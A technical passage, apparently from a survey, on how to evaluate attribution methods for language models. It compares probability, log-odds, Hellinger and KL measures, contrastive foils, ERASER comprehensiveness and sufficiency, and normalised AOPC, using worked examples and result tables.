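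| Target's probability | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 2.82 |
| 0.9999 to 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 4.62 |
| 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 4.62 |

In the second row, the chance that the model writes something other than the target has gone up a hundredfold, but the probability and log-probability barely change. Log-odds would work better for an evaluator who wants to explain near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a surname. Log-probability can also exaggerate a change. In the third row, the target was already unlikely, yet its log-probability changes about five times as much as that of "Tokyo". A few prompts like this can dominate an average of log-probabilities.

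Log-probabilities do have a simple interpretation, though, and they add up over the tokens of a text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) build an attribution method on them in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. A prompt token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability when that token is unknown. To compute the second probability, they average over every vocabulary token that could fill the position, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt, instead of deleting the token. A score of 2 means that the token made the response $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

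The best of these quantities to explain seems to depend on the attribution method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that, in tests on image models, GradCAM and related methods did better when explaining probabilities, while methods like integrated gradients did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated.

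A test should use the same quantity that the attribution explains. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026; not the Nguyen of the film-review experiments) makes this a general rule for evaluation. If an attribution explains the logit but predicts changes in probability badly, it may still be correct about the logit. Evaluators can break the rule without noticing. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers written in PyTorch usually leave out the softmax step. Popular attribution tools therefore often explain the logit even when the method was designed for probabilities.

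### When every removal scores the same

When Zhao and Shan adapted a test from classifiers to GPT and OPT models, they originally planned to measure how much a perturbation lowered the target's probability. But the probability after the perturbation was often close to zero, so the drop was close to $p(y \mid x)$, the target's original probability.

Measuring the fall in the target's probability can hide differences between attributions. Suppose the target, "Tokyo", starts at 0.90. Removing the words that one attribution ranks highest lowers it to 0.004, and removing those that another ranks highest lowers it to 0.00004. The second removal leaves the target a hundred times less likely than the first does, but the falls are 0.896 and 0.89996, which differ by less than half a percent. On a prompt where the target starts at 0.30, both attributions would score about 0.30. An average over many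 prompts would then mostly reflect the model's initial confidence in the target, which is the same for every attribution.

Classifiers with two labels rarely have this problem. Without useful input, a classifier still divides its probability between only two labels, so each gets one half if the split is equal. GPT-2 divides its probability among tens of thousands of tokens, and an equal split would give "Tokyo" about 0.00002. Once a perturbation has destroyed the relevant context, the target's probability will therefore almost always fall close to zero.

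Zhao and Shan considered rescaling the falls but rejected this as too much trouble, because different inputs might need different scales. Dividing by the starting probability, the most obvious choice, wouldn't help anyway, since the two falls above would still be nearly equal, at 0.9956 and 0.99996. Logarithms would separate them clearly, at 5.4 and 10.0, but it is less clear that a test should separate them. Once the probability of "Tokyo" is down to 0.004, the model already gives the answer little weight, and a further fall may depend mainly on how badly the perturbation has damaged the sentence.

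The near-zero probabilities are also partly due to the perturbation. Zhao and Shan blanked out parts of every prompt token's vector at once, which is much harsher than deleting a word or two. They report seeing these probabilities in their experiments but don't give a measured rate, so we can't tell how often they would occur in a test with a milder perturbation.

### Distances over the whole vocabulary

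Their solution was to replace the fall in one probability with a distance between two distributions. Let $P$ be the next-token distribution for the full prompt and $Q$ the one for the perturbed prompt. The Hellinger distance between them is

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \big(\sqrt{P(v)} - \sqrt{Q(v)}\big)^2}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no token has a positive probability in both. Zhao and Shan chose it because it is simple and symmetric, and because its range is close to that of the quantity it replaced.

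The square roots magnify differences between small probabilities. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions in the saturated example, the Hellinger distance is 0.790 for the first removal and 0.823 for the second. That difference is about eight times the difference between the two drops in probability. The sum also covers all the other tokens, so two removals that both leave "Tokyo" near zero can get different scores if the model switches to different words. However, the distance cannot exceed 1, so two removals that both leave hardly any overlap with the original distribution both score close to 1 and are again hard to tell apart.

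A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence from the model's output distribution on the full prompt to its distribution on the perturbed prompt is the average fall in log-probability across all tokens, weighted by each token's original probability. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. When the model is almost certain of one token, the divergence is close to the fall in that token's log-probability. When the model is undecided, the divergence averages over all the plausible continuations.

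These are the results for the two invented cases:

| Measure | A: delete "Japan" | B: delete "very" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the top prediction change? | no | yes |
| Fall in the target's probability | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.475 | 0.011 |
| KL divergence, full to perturbed (nats) | 0.73 | 0.0005 |
| KL divergence, perturbed to full (nats) | 1.39 | 0.0005 |

The calculation treats "all others together" as one token. Counting those tokens separately could only increase the distances, so the Case A figures are minimums. The Case B figures are exact if the other tokens keep their probabilities.

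Every graded measure in the table ranks "Japan" far above "very", whereas the flip test ranked them in the opposite order. The Hellinger distance is about 43 times as large for "Japan" as for "very", while the KL divergence is about 1,500 times as large. For small changes, KL is roughly four times the square of the Hellinger distance, so averages of KL give hardly any weight to modest effects.

KL also depends on the direction. From the full prompt to the perturbed one, it weights each token by its original probability, and nearly all of the 0.73 comes from the probability "Tokyo" lost. The other direction weights each token by its new probability. "Paris" contributes 0.75 nats and the other tokens 0.98, because they gained probability, while "Tokyo" and "Kyoto" reduce the total to 1.39. The first direction is the right one for measuring which predictions the removed word had supported, though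 the second may be better for measuring what the model would predict without the word. Papers that report "the KL divergence" need to specify the direction.

Zhao and Shan describe earlier work by Cífka and Liutkus, who lengthened the context to the left of the target one token at a time and used KL to measure how much each added token changed the prediction. A token scores high if it adds information that the tokens already in the context had not supplied, so a token that repeats something important scores low.

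The drawback of any distance over the vocabulary is that it also counts shifts among tokens other than the one being explained. Suppose a prompt reads "She poured the children some", and the model gives "water" a probability of 0.30 and spreads the rest over milk, juice and lemonade. Replacing "children" with "colleagues" leaves "water" at 0.30 but moves the rest to wine, beer and coffee. If the two sets of drinks don't overlap, the Hellinger distance is $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$, much more than in Case A. An attribution for "water" would be right to give "children" a score near zero, but a test using this distance would penalise it.

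Distances also don't show whether removing a word raised or lowered the target's probability. A removal that raises it from 0.35 to 0.90 gets the same Hellinger distance as one that lowers it from 0.90 to 0.35, if the changes in the other tokens are reversed too. Yet the first word had been reducing the target's probability, while the second had been increasing it. These formulas also ignore meaning. If "Kyoto" and "the" start with the same probability, the distance is the same whichever of them gains the probability that "Tokyo" loses.

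Under Nguyen's rule, a distance over the vocabulary suits an attribution that explains the model's whole prediction at a position. Most attributions, including ReAGent's, explain one target token. Zhao and Shan nevertheless test ReAGent and seven competing methods with the Hellinger distance, which compares whole distributions. All eight methods face the same mismatch, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but a method could score lower for ignoring words that affected only the probabilities of other tokens.

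### Only the most probable tokens

A compromise is to track the $K$ most probable tokens. In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) propose two such measures, along with an attribution method that adapts Shapley values to a sentence's grammatical structure. They argue that testing only the top token doesn't suit models that choose at random among the $K$ most probable tokens. They set $K$ to 10 because most of their sentences have several reasonable continuations.

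Both measures keep only the highest-scored words of the input. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the input that remains, and let $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K$ be the model's $K$ most probable tokens for the full input $x$. For one input, the measures are

$$\text{div@}K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( p(\hat{y}_k \mid x) - p(\hat{y}_k \mid \tilde{x}) \big), \qquad \text{acc@}K = \frac{\text{number of tokens in both top-}K\text{ lists}}{K}$$

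and Amara and colleagues average each over all the inputs. (Their printed formula starts the first sum at $k=0$, which would make eleven tokens when $K$ is 10 and is presumably a slip.) A faithful attribution should give a low div@K and a high acc@K, because the words it keeps should be enough to support the original predictions.

Amara and colleagues call the first measure "probability divergence", but it isn't a divergence in the usual sense. The differences keep their signs, so gains and losses cancel, and the measure gives only the fall in the $K$ tokens' combined probability. In Case B with $K=2$, "tired" loses 0.01 and "sleepy" gains 0.01, for a total of zero. That is sensible for two near-synonyms, but the total would also be zero if "tired" fell from 0.40 to 0.01 and "sleepy" rose from 0.01 to 0.40, or if "Tokyo" and "Kyoto" swapped probabilities. In Case A, div@2 is 0.56, and acc@2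 is one half because "Paris" replaces "Kyoto" in second place. Only acc@2 reflects the entry of "Paris" into the top two. Unlike div@K, though, acc@K depends only on which tokens are in the top $K$, so, like the flip test, it doesn't measure how far the probabilities moved.

Amara and colleagues tested several attribution methods on sentences of 5 to 15 tokens, using GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. These are the div@10 scores on one of their three datasets, a collection of general statements, when they kept half of the words:

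| Attribution method | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.572 | 0.711 |
| LIME | 0.590 | 0.689 |
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 0.257 | 0.760 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.283 | 0.786 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.350 | 0.638 |

Occlusion and sampled Shapley values are the best methods for GPT-2 but worse than random scores for Mistral. The other two datasets show the same reversal. Amara and colleagues conclude that these two methods explain Mistral's predictions poorly. Another possible explanation is that the test is close to saturated, which can happen with the combined probability of ten tokens just as it does with a single token's probability. The combined probability can't exceed 1, and for Mistral every method, including SyntaxShap, loses at least 0.64 of it. Mistral may be unable to make anything like its original prediction from half of a ten-token sentence, whichever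 half remains.

### Contrast with a foil

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* takes the opposite approach and narrows the question to why a model predicted one token instead of another. Yin and Neubig (2022) argue that the choice of a token depends on many features at once, such as part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and that an ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all of them. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give most of the credit to the last word before the prediction, here "from", which explains the "-ing" ending but not why the modelchose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". When Yin and Neubig ask why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the attribution points to "dog". When they replace "crying" with "walking" in that question, it points to "stop".

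They adapt three attribution methods by replacing the target's output with the difference between the target's output and the foil's. For occlusion, with $f$ as the foil and $x_{\neg i}$ as the input with token $i$ blanked out, the score based on logits is

$$S^*_i = \big(\ell_y(x) - \ell_f(x)\big) - \big(\ell_y(x_{\neg i}) - \ell_f(x_{\neg i})\big) = \ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(f \mid x)} - \ln \frac{p(y \mid x_{\neg i})}{p(f \mid x_{\neg i})}$$

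The second form follows because the sum over the vocabulary cancels in the ratio. Any change that raises all the logits equally also cancels, so the contrast removes the main weakness of the logit. Only two tokens enter the formula, so shifts among "milk", "juice" and "wine" don't affect the comparison of "water" and "tea".

A perturbation test can use the same quantity by measuring how far the log-odds of the target over the foil fall. In Case A, removing "Japan" lowers the log-odds of "Tokyo" over "Kyoto" by 0.66 and the log-odds of "Tokyo" over "Paris" by 5.96, because "Japan" does little to favour one Japanese city over another but strongly favours a Japanese city over a French one. Differences in probability would show this less clearly. They would fall by 0.54 and 0.70, and both falls would mostly reflect the 0.55 drop in the probability of "Tokyo" itself.

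Yin and Neubig tested contrastive attributions in three ways. First, they took twelve types of sentence pair from BLiMP, where the two sentences differ minimally and only one is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and the same sentence with "himself". For each type, they wrote a rule to find the input word that determines the correct choice, here "Katherine". In both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive attributions generally ranked that word higher than ordinary ones did, and for most methods this advantage grew with the word's distance from the target. Ordinary attributions did not always beat random scores.

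However, grammar only shows what a model ought to use, and the model may get "herself" right for some other reason. This result is therefore closer to a test of plausibility, which is how *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) classifies the work.

In the second test, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. They made 4,000 guesses in all:

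| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Occlusion, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Occlusion, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions did significantly better, but only by about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, even students with contrastive explanations did little better than chance. The design also suited the contrastive versions, which addressed the same either-or question the students faced. The study measured usefulness, and an explanation can help people guess without being faithful.

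In their third experiment, Yin and Neubig took the ten most frequent words in every major part of speech as targets. For each target, they computed GPT-2's contrastive attributions against 10,000 foils in 500 sentences, then grouped foils that led to similar attributions. The foils in a group were often related in grammar or meaning. For the target "he", one group included "she", "her" and "herself", and for "man", one included "fruit", "ship" and other inanimate things. The target "black" had one group of colours and another of words like "Asian", "Chinese" and "English". The attribution for "black" therefore depends systematically on whether the alternative is another colour or another description of people, while an ordinary attribution combines these contrasts into a single list of scores.

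### Who chooses the foil?

Ideally, the foil comes from a person's question about the model's output. A developer who asks why a model wrote "he" about a nurse almost certainly wants to know why it didn't write "she". But many evaluations run over thousands of prompts that nobody has asked about, so they need a rule for choosing the foil.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh write that analysing a language model's whole output space "provides limited insight", so they contrast the predicted label with the runner-up, the label with the second-highest logit. Their tasks have two or four labels, and the runner-up among those is a real alternative. In an open vocabulary, it may not be. In Case B the runner-up is "sleepy", and an attribution that explains "tired" as opposed to "sleepy" doesn't explain why the hikers were tired as opposed to hungry or happy. In Case A it is "Kyoto", the foil that makes "Japan"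 look unimportant. The runner-up may even be the target in another spelling.

Other rules use many foils at once. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), which covers text classifiers, contrasts two classes and leaves combinations of foils to future work. Wang and Wang's weighted contrast is one such combination. It compares the target with every rival in proportion to the rival's probability, which amounts to measuring the log-odds of "Tokyo" against all other tokens. Deleting "Japan" lowers this measure by 2.82, which is between the figures for "Kyoto" and "Paris", and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a foil. But the model's original probabilities set the initial weights. "Paris" starts at 0.001, so it has a weight of only 0.01 in the gradient, even though it gains the most of any rival when "Japan" is deleted.

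A plain average over all the rivals is worse, because it gives each one the same tiny weight and the few that matter barely affect it. In the image experiments of Eriksson and colleagues, attributions with this kind of contrast looked almost the same as those with none. With 50,257 tokens, most of the rivals in the average would be fragments and symbols that had almost no chance of coming next.

The choice of foil can change the measured importance of "Japan" by a factor of nine, so an evaluator who picks the foil after seeing the attributions can make almost any method look good. The evaluator should fix the foil, or the rule for choosing it, beforehand and report it with the result. The foil can also be a group of tokens, with their probabilities added. Comparing "Tokyo" with all cities outside Japan tests whether the model used the country, and comparing it with all other Japanese cities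 tests whether the model used the word "capital". Grouping also lets the evaluator count "Tokyo" and "TOKYO" as the same answer.

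## How do comprehensiveness and sufficiency work, and where do they fail?

An evaluator who tracks the target's probability must still choose which tokens to remove from the input. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence for each label, proposed two measures that are now widely used. Both start from the rationale, the set of tokens that an attribution ranks highest, up to a chosen size. The evaluator removes the rationale to compute comprehensiveness, and removes everything else to compute sufficiency.

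### The two formulas

Let $x \setminus R$ be the input without the rationale $R$, and let $x_R$ be the rationale alone. For a target $y$,

$$\text{comp}(R) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus R), \qquad \text{suff}(R) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_R)$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better because removing the tokens that supported a prediction should make that prediction less likely. Lower sufficiency is better because those tokens alone should be enough to support the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a rationale that is sufficient in the ordinary sense scores close to zero.

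Both scores can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative if the model becomes more confident when the rationale is removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Sufficiency is negative if the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. One of their classifiers, which read articles about medical trials, scored −0.128 on sufficiency with rationales from LIME. Lower sufficiency counts as better, so −0.128 ranks above a perfect match of zero, even though a model that is more confident after reading a few words than after reading the whole article is behaving differently on the two inputs.

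Neither formula penalises unnecessary words. A rationale that contains the whole text has a sufficiency of exactly zero, which is a good score, and its comprehensiveness is usually high because removing it leaves the model with no text. The scores are therefore meaningful only when the size of the rationale is limited.

### Redundant cues and joint cues

Two invented examples show how the measures can disagree. In the first, a film review contains two words of praise, "superb" and "loved". A classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the full review, 0.94 if only one of them is present, and 0.10 if neither is. In the second, a review calls a film "not good". The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the full review, 0.50 for "not" alone, and 0.05 for the review without "not". The table also includes rationales with both words, assuming that the two words alone give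 the same probability as the full review and that the second review gives 0.50 without "not good".

| Rationale | Full text | Rationale removed | Only rationale kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "superb", "loved" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| "not" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| "not", "good" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

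"Superb" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the model can still make the same prediction from "loved" when "superb" is removed. "Not" is necessary for the prediction but not sufficient, because it means little without the word it negates. Measuring only comprehensiveness would therefore make "superb" look irrelevant, while measuring only sufficiency would give "not" a very low score.

The last row is more troubling because "not good" is plainly a better explanation than "not", yet its comprehensiveness is less than half as high. Removing only "not" leaves "good", which is evidence for the opposite label. Much of the 0.85 therefore comes from a word that the rationale left out. A more complete rationale can score worse on comprehensiveness, which is one reason to report sufficiency too.

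Both patterns occur in real data. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the measures to evidence that people had marked. In a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotators had marked one. That attack alone fully preserved the classifier's prediction, but removing it lowered the probability by only 0.001. In another case, a model compared a sentence about a man who "sits" on a couch with one in which he is "laying" down. The model lost nearly all its confidence both when those two words were removed and when only those two words were kept.

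Carton and colleagues also found a way to tell the patterns apart without inspecting each text. They drop a growing share of the rationale's tokens at random and recompute both measures at each step. If the tokens are redundant, the rationale stays sufficient because the remaining tokens still support the prediction, but comprehensiveness falls fast because the dropped tokens return to the rest of the text and support the prediction from there. If the tokens work only in combination, the rationale soon stops being sufficient, while comprehensiveness falls slowly. In the table, dropping "loved" from the two-word rationale lowers comprehensiveness from 0.85 to 0.01 and barely affects sufficiency. On three classification tasks, including two with film reviews, the marked evidence was largely redundant. The tokens depended more on one another in e-SNLI and a reading-comprehension dataset, both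 of which require the model to relate two pieces of text.

### From one rationale to a curve

Computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency requires choosing how many tokens go into the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average length of the evidence that people had marked in each dataset. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that many datasets have no such markings, and that choosing a separate length for each dataset makes scores incomparable between datasets. As an alternative, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

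Here is the computation for the story about the flight to Japan, with "Tokyo" as the target, a prompt of 40 tokens and invented probabilities. The evaluator sorts the tokens by score and runs the model once on the full prompt, which gives 0.90. For each of the five sizes, the evaluator then runs the model once without the top tokens and once with only those tokens, for eleven runs in all. (One percent of 40 tokens is less than one token, so the smallest rationale contains just "Japan".)

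| Share of tokens | Tokens | Probability with rationale removed | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only rationale kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.004 | 0.896 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.197 | 0.703 |

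DeYoung and colleagues call such an average the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC. The name comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), in which Samek and colleagues destroyed regions of an image in order of their scores and measured how far the classifier's output fell. In a plot of the output against the number of regions destroyed, a good ranking gives a curve that drops early and leaves a large area above it.

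Researchers who work on images often report the area under the curve instead. *RISE* (2018) introduced the deletion score, which is the area under the target's probability as the highest-scored pixels disappear, and the insertion score, which is the area under the same probability as those pixels appear on a blank or featureless image. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion. These scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency in another form. In the table, the average probability with the rationale removed is 0.14, and subtracting it from 0.90 gives the comprehensiveness of 0.76. Subtracting the average of 0.197 with only the rationale kept gives the sufficiency of 0.703. For one input and one set of sizes, the two conventions must rank attributions identically.

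The choice of sizes matters. Four of the five sizes in ERASER cover a fifth of the text or less, so the average mostly reflects small rationales. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), image researchers typically continue until they have covered every pixel, though some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. In short texts, several sizes can come to the same number of tokens. For example, the sentence pairs in e-SNLI average 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% are both less than one token.

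The formula printed by DeYoung and colleagues sums over rationale sizes starting from zero and divides by six. A rationale of size zero adds nothing to comprehensiveness, so the 0.76 in the table would become 0.63. For sufficiency, size zero means keeping no tokens, which would add almost 0.90 to the sum and give an average of 0.74. Every attribution for the same input gets the same extra term, so their order doesn't change, but scores from programs that handle this term differently are not comparable.

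To give the scores a reference point, DeYoung and colleagues also computed them for random attributions. These are the averages over the five sizes on two of their datasets:

| Source of the scores | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
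| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME is the best method in every column, perhaps partly because it, like the two metrics, works by altering the input. On e-SNLI, attention is slightly better than random by comprehensiveness and clearly worse than random by sufficiency, so a paper's conclusion could depend on which metric it reported. What counts as a good score also depends on the dataset. A sufficiency of 0.389 is the best result on e-SNLI but would be worse than random on the film reviews.

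### What a language model does with a fragment

A two-label classifier can probably still pick the right label when "superb" is the only word it receives. But a language model given only "Japan" is unlikely to predict "Tokyo", even though "Japan" is the word that best explains that prediction in the full prompt, because "is", a comma, a possessive ending or thousands of other tokens could also come next.

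This affects sufficiency much more than comprehensiveness. In the worked example, removing one token leaves 39, so the model still has a story to continue, whereas keeping only one token leaves no story. The target's probability stays near zero for the three smallest rationales, and almost any other choice of one, two or four tokens would score about the same. Zhao and Shan found this kind of saturation with harsher perturbations. Only the two largest rationales can separate a good attribution from a bad one. Even if those two restored the full probability of 0.90, the average sufficiency would be 0.53, which looks poor to anyone used to classifiers.

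*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) makes a similar point about images. It prefers deletion tests because they start from the real image and stay close to it, at least at first, while insertion tests start from an arbitrary baseline far from the image, such as a black square. It also reports that insertion scores improve when an attribution spreads credit widely and brings in secondary information, so the two tests favour different styles of attribution.

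In text, sufficiency often depends partly on grammar. A language model is unlikely to name a capital unless the last few words of the prompt call for that kind of noun. An attribution that ranks those words high will get a better sufficiency score than one that ranks "Japan" first and those words low, even if the evaluator wants to know why the model chose "Tokyo" over "Paris". Yin and Neubig observed that ordinary attributions already favour the last word before the target, so sufficiency may reward a tendency that makes them less useful. Measuring the log-odds of "Tokyo" over "Paris" should reduce the problem, because broken grammar makes both cities less likely. Evaluators could also keep the last few tokens in every fragment and compare how the attributions rank the rest, but the score would then no longer cover the whole prompt.

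The largest rationales in the table contribute little to the comparison of comprehensiveness, because the target's probability is near zero for most attributions once half of the prompt is removed. An evaluator of a language model might reasonably use small rationales for comprehensiveness and large ones for sufficiency, and report each size separately instead of the average.

### Correcting for the default answer

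A classifier's default answer can distort both these measures and flip tests. Carton and colleagues' model for detecting personal attacks answered "no attack" when the input was empty. For a harmless comment, annotators had marked nothing, and this empty rationale scored as almost perfectly sufficient because the model gave the same answer when given no text.

Their correction compares each score with what the model does on an empty input, written $\varnothing$. They first replace negative falls with zero and turn sufficiency round so that higher is better. They then divide by the "null difference" $D$, the fall in probability when all the text disappears. After some algebra, their formulas reduce to

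$$D = \max\big(0,\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

$$\text{NormSuff}(R) = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_R)\big)}{D}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(R) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus R)\big)}{D}$$

with both results limited to the range from 0 to 1. A normalised sufficiency of 0 means that the rationale is no better than an empty input, and 1 means that it supports the prediction as well as the full text. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use the same formulas with vectors of zeros in place of the empty input, and average over the same five sizes as ERASER.

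For the review with two words of praise, suppose an empty input gives 0.10, the same as a review with neither word. Then $D$ is 0.85, and "superb" scores 0.99 on normalised sufficiency and 0.01 on normalised comprehensiveness. For the "not good" review, suppose the empty input gives 0.50, so $D$ is 0.40. "Not" scores 0 on normalised sufficiency because, given that word alone, the model assigns "negative" no higher a probability than it would with no text. Its normalised comprehensiveness would be above 2 but is capped at 1.

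On the Wikipedia comments, this correction sharply lowered the sufficiency of the "no attack" rationales. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims that a text supports or refutes, it removed most of the gap in comprehensiveness between the two labels. On the film reviews, a gap between labels remained, so the default answer explains only some of the differences.

For language models the correction usually does much less. An empty prompt gives "Tokyo" a probability near zero, so $D$ is almost equal to $p(y \mid x)$ and the formulas become

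$$\text{NormSuff}(R) \approx \frac{p(y \mid x_R)}{p(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(R) \approx 1 - \frac{p(y \mid x \setminus R)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Dividing by the starting probability puts high- and low-probability predictions on the same scale, which helps when averaging over prompts, but it doesn't fix saturation. For a very common token such as "the", the target may be as likely with an empty prompt as with the full one. $D$ is then zero and the scores are undefined, so the evaluator needs a rule for such tokens, probably to leave them out.

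### Why scores from different models don't compare

Many researchers have used AOPC to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven such studies in leading venues. They argue that these comparisons are unsound because the best and worst scores an attribution can reach differ between models.

They show this with four small functions of four inputs, each equal to 0 or 1. All four functions give 1 when every input is 1, and 0 when every input is 0:

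$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and", so $f_3$ contains redundant cues and $f_4$ contains joint ones. Edin and colleagues remove the inputs one at a time and average the fall over all four steps. They start with the highest-scored input for comprehensiveness and the lowest-scored for sufficiency, so the sufficiency test keeps a smaller rationale at each step.

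The correct attribution for $f_1$ is simply its list of weights. Removing inputs in that order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for a comprehensiveness of 0.75. The same calculation for $f_2$ gives 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, or 0.90. Both attributions are perfectly faithful, but $f_2$ gets the better score because it depends mainly on one input. These are the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can reach:

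| Function | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, spread over four inputs | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, mostly one input | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$, redundant cues | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$, joint cues | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for $f_4$ has higher comprehensiveness than the best possible ranking for $f_3$. Carton and colleagues' correction can't fix this because the null difference is 1 for all four functions.

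Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and that input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

(This rescaling subtracts the lowest value, as their algorithm does, although the equation in their paper has the highest value in the numerator.) With this rescaling, the correct attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ both reach a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

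Even after rescaling, a faithful attribution may not score perfectly on both measures. For $f_3$, the highest comprehensiveness requires ranking $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the top, so that both copies of the stronger cue are removed early. The best sufficiency requires ranking one input from each pair at the top, because one copy of each cue is enough to keep the output at 1. No ranking can do both, so when cues are redundant, a method that does well on one measure may have to do badly on the other, whatever the scale.

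### Finding the limits and paying for them

The exact version of NAOPC tries every order of removing the tokens. Edin and colleagues state that this takes $N!$ runs of the model for $N$ tokens, which is 479 million runs for an input of 12 tokens. A program that stored its results could use far fewer runs, since 12 tokens have only 4,096 subsets to mask, but both approaches are infeasible for a prompt of 100 tokens.

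The practical version uses beam search to compare orders for removing tokens. Starting with no tokens removed, it extends each candidate order with every remaining token, runs the model, and adds the fall in the output to the candidate's running total. It keeps the $B$ candidates with the highest totals and repeats until every token is gone. A second search keeps the lowest totals. Edin and colleagues double $B$ until the upper and lower limits stop changing. The method works because AOPC is a sum over steps that depends only on the order of the tokens, as Zhou and Shah showed for comprehensiveness and sufficiency in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022).

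Edin and colleagues tested twelve classifiers, built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, with eight attribution methods on five datasets. They searched exhaustively for the highest attainable AOPC on 339 restaurant and business reviews of at most 12 tokens, and found that it was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first classifier and poor for the second.

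They then ranked the models and the attribution methods before and after rescaling. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the rankings are unrelated:

| Dataset (longer texts) | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
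| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
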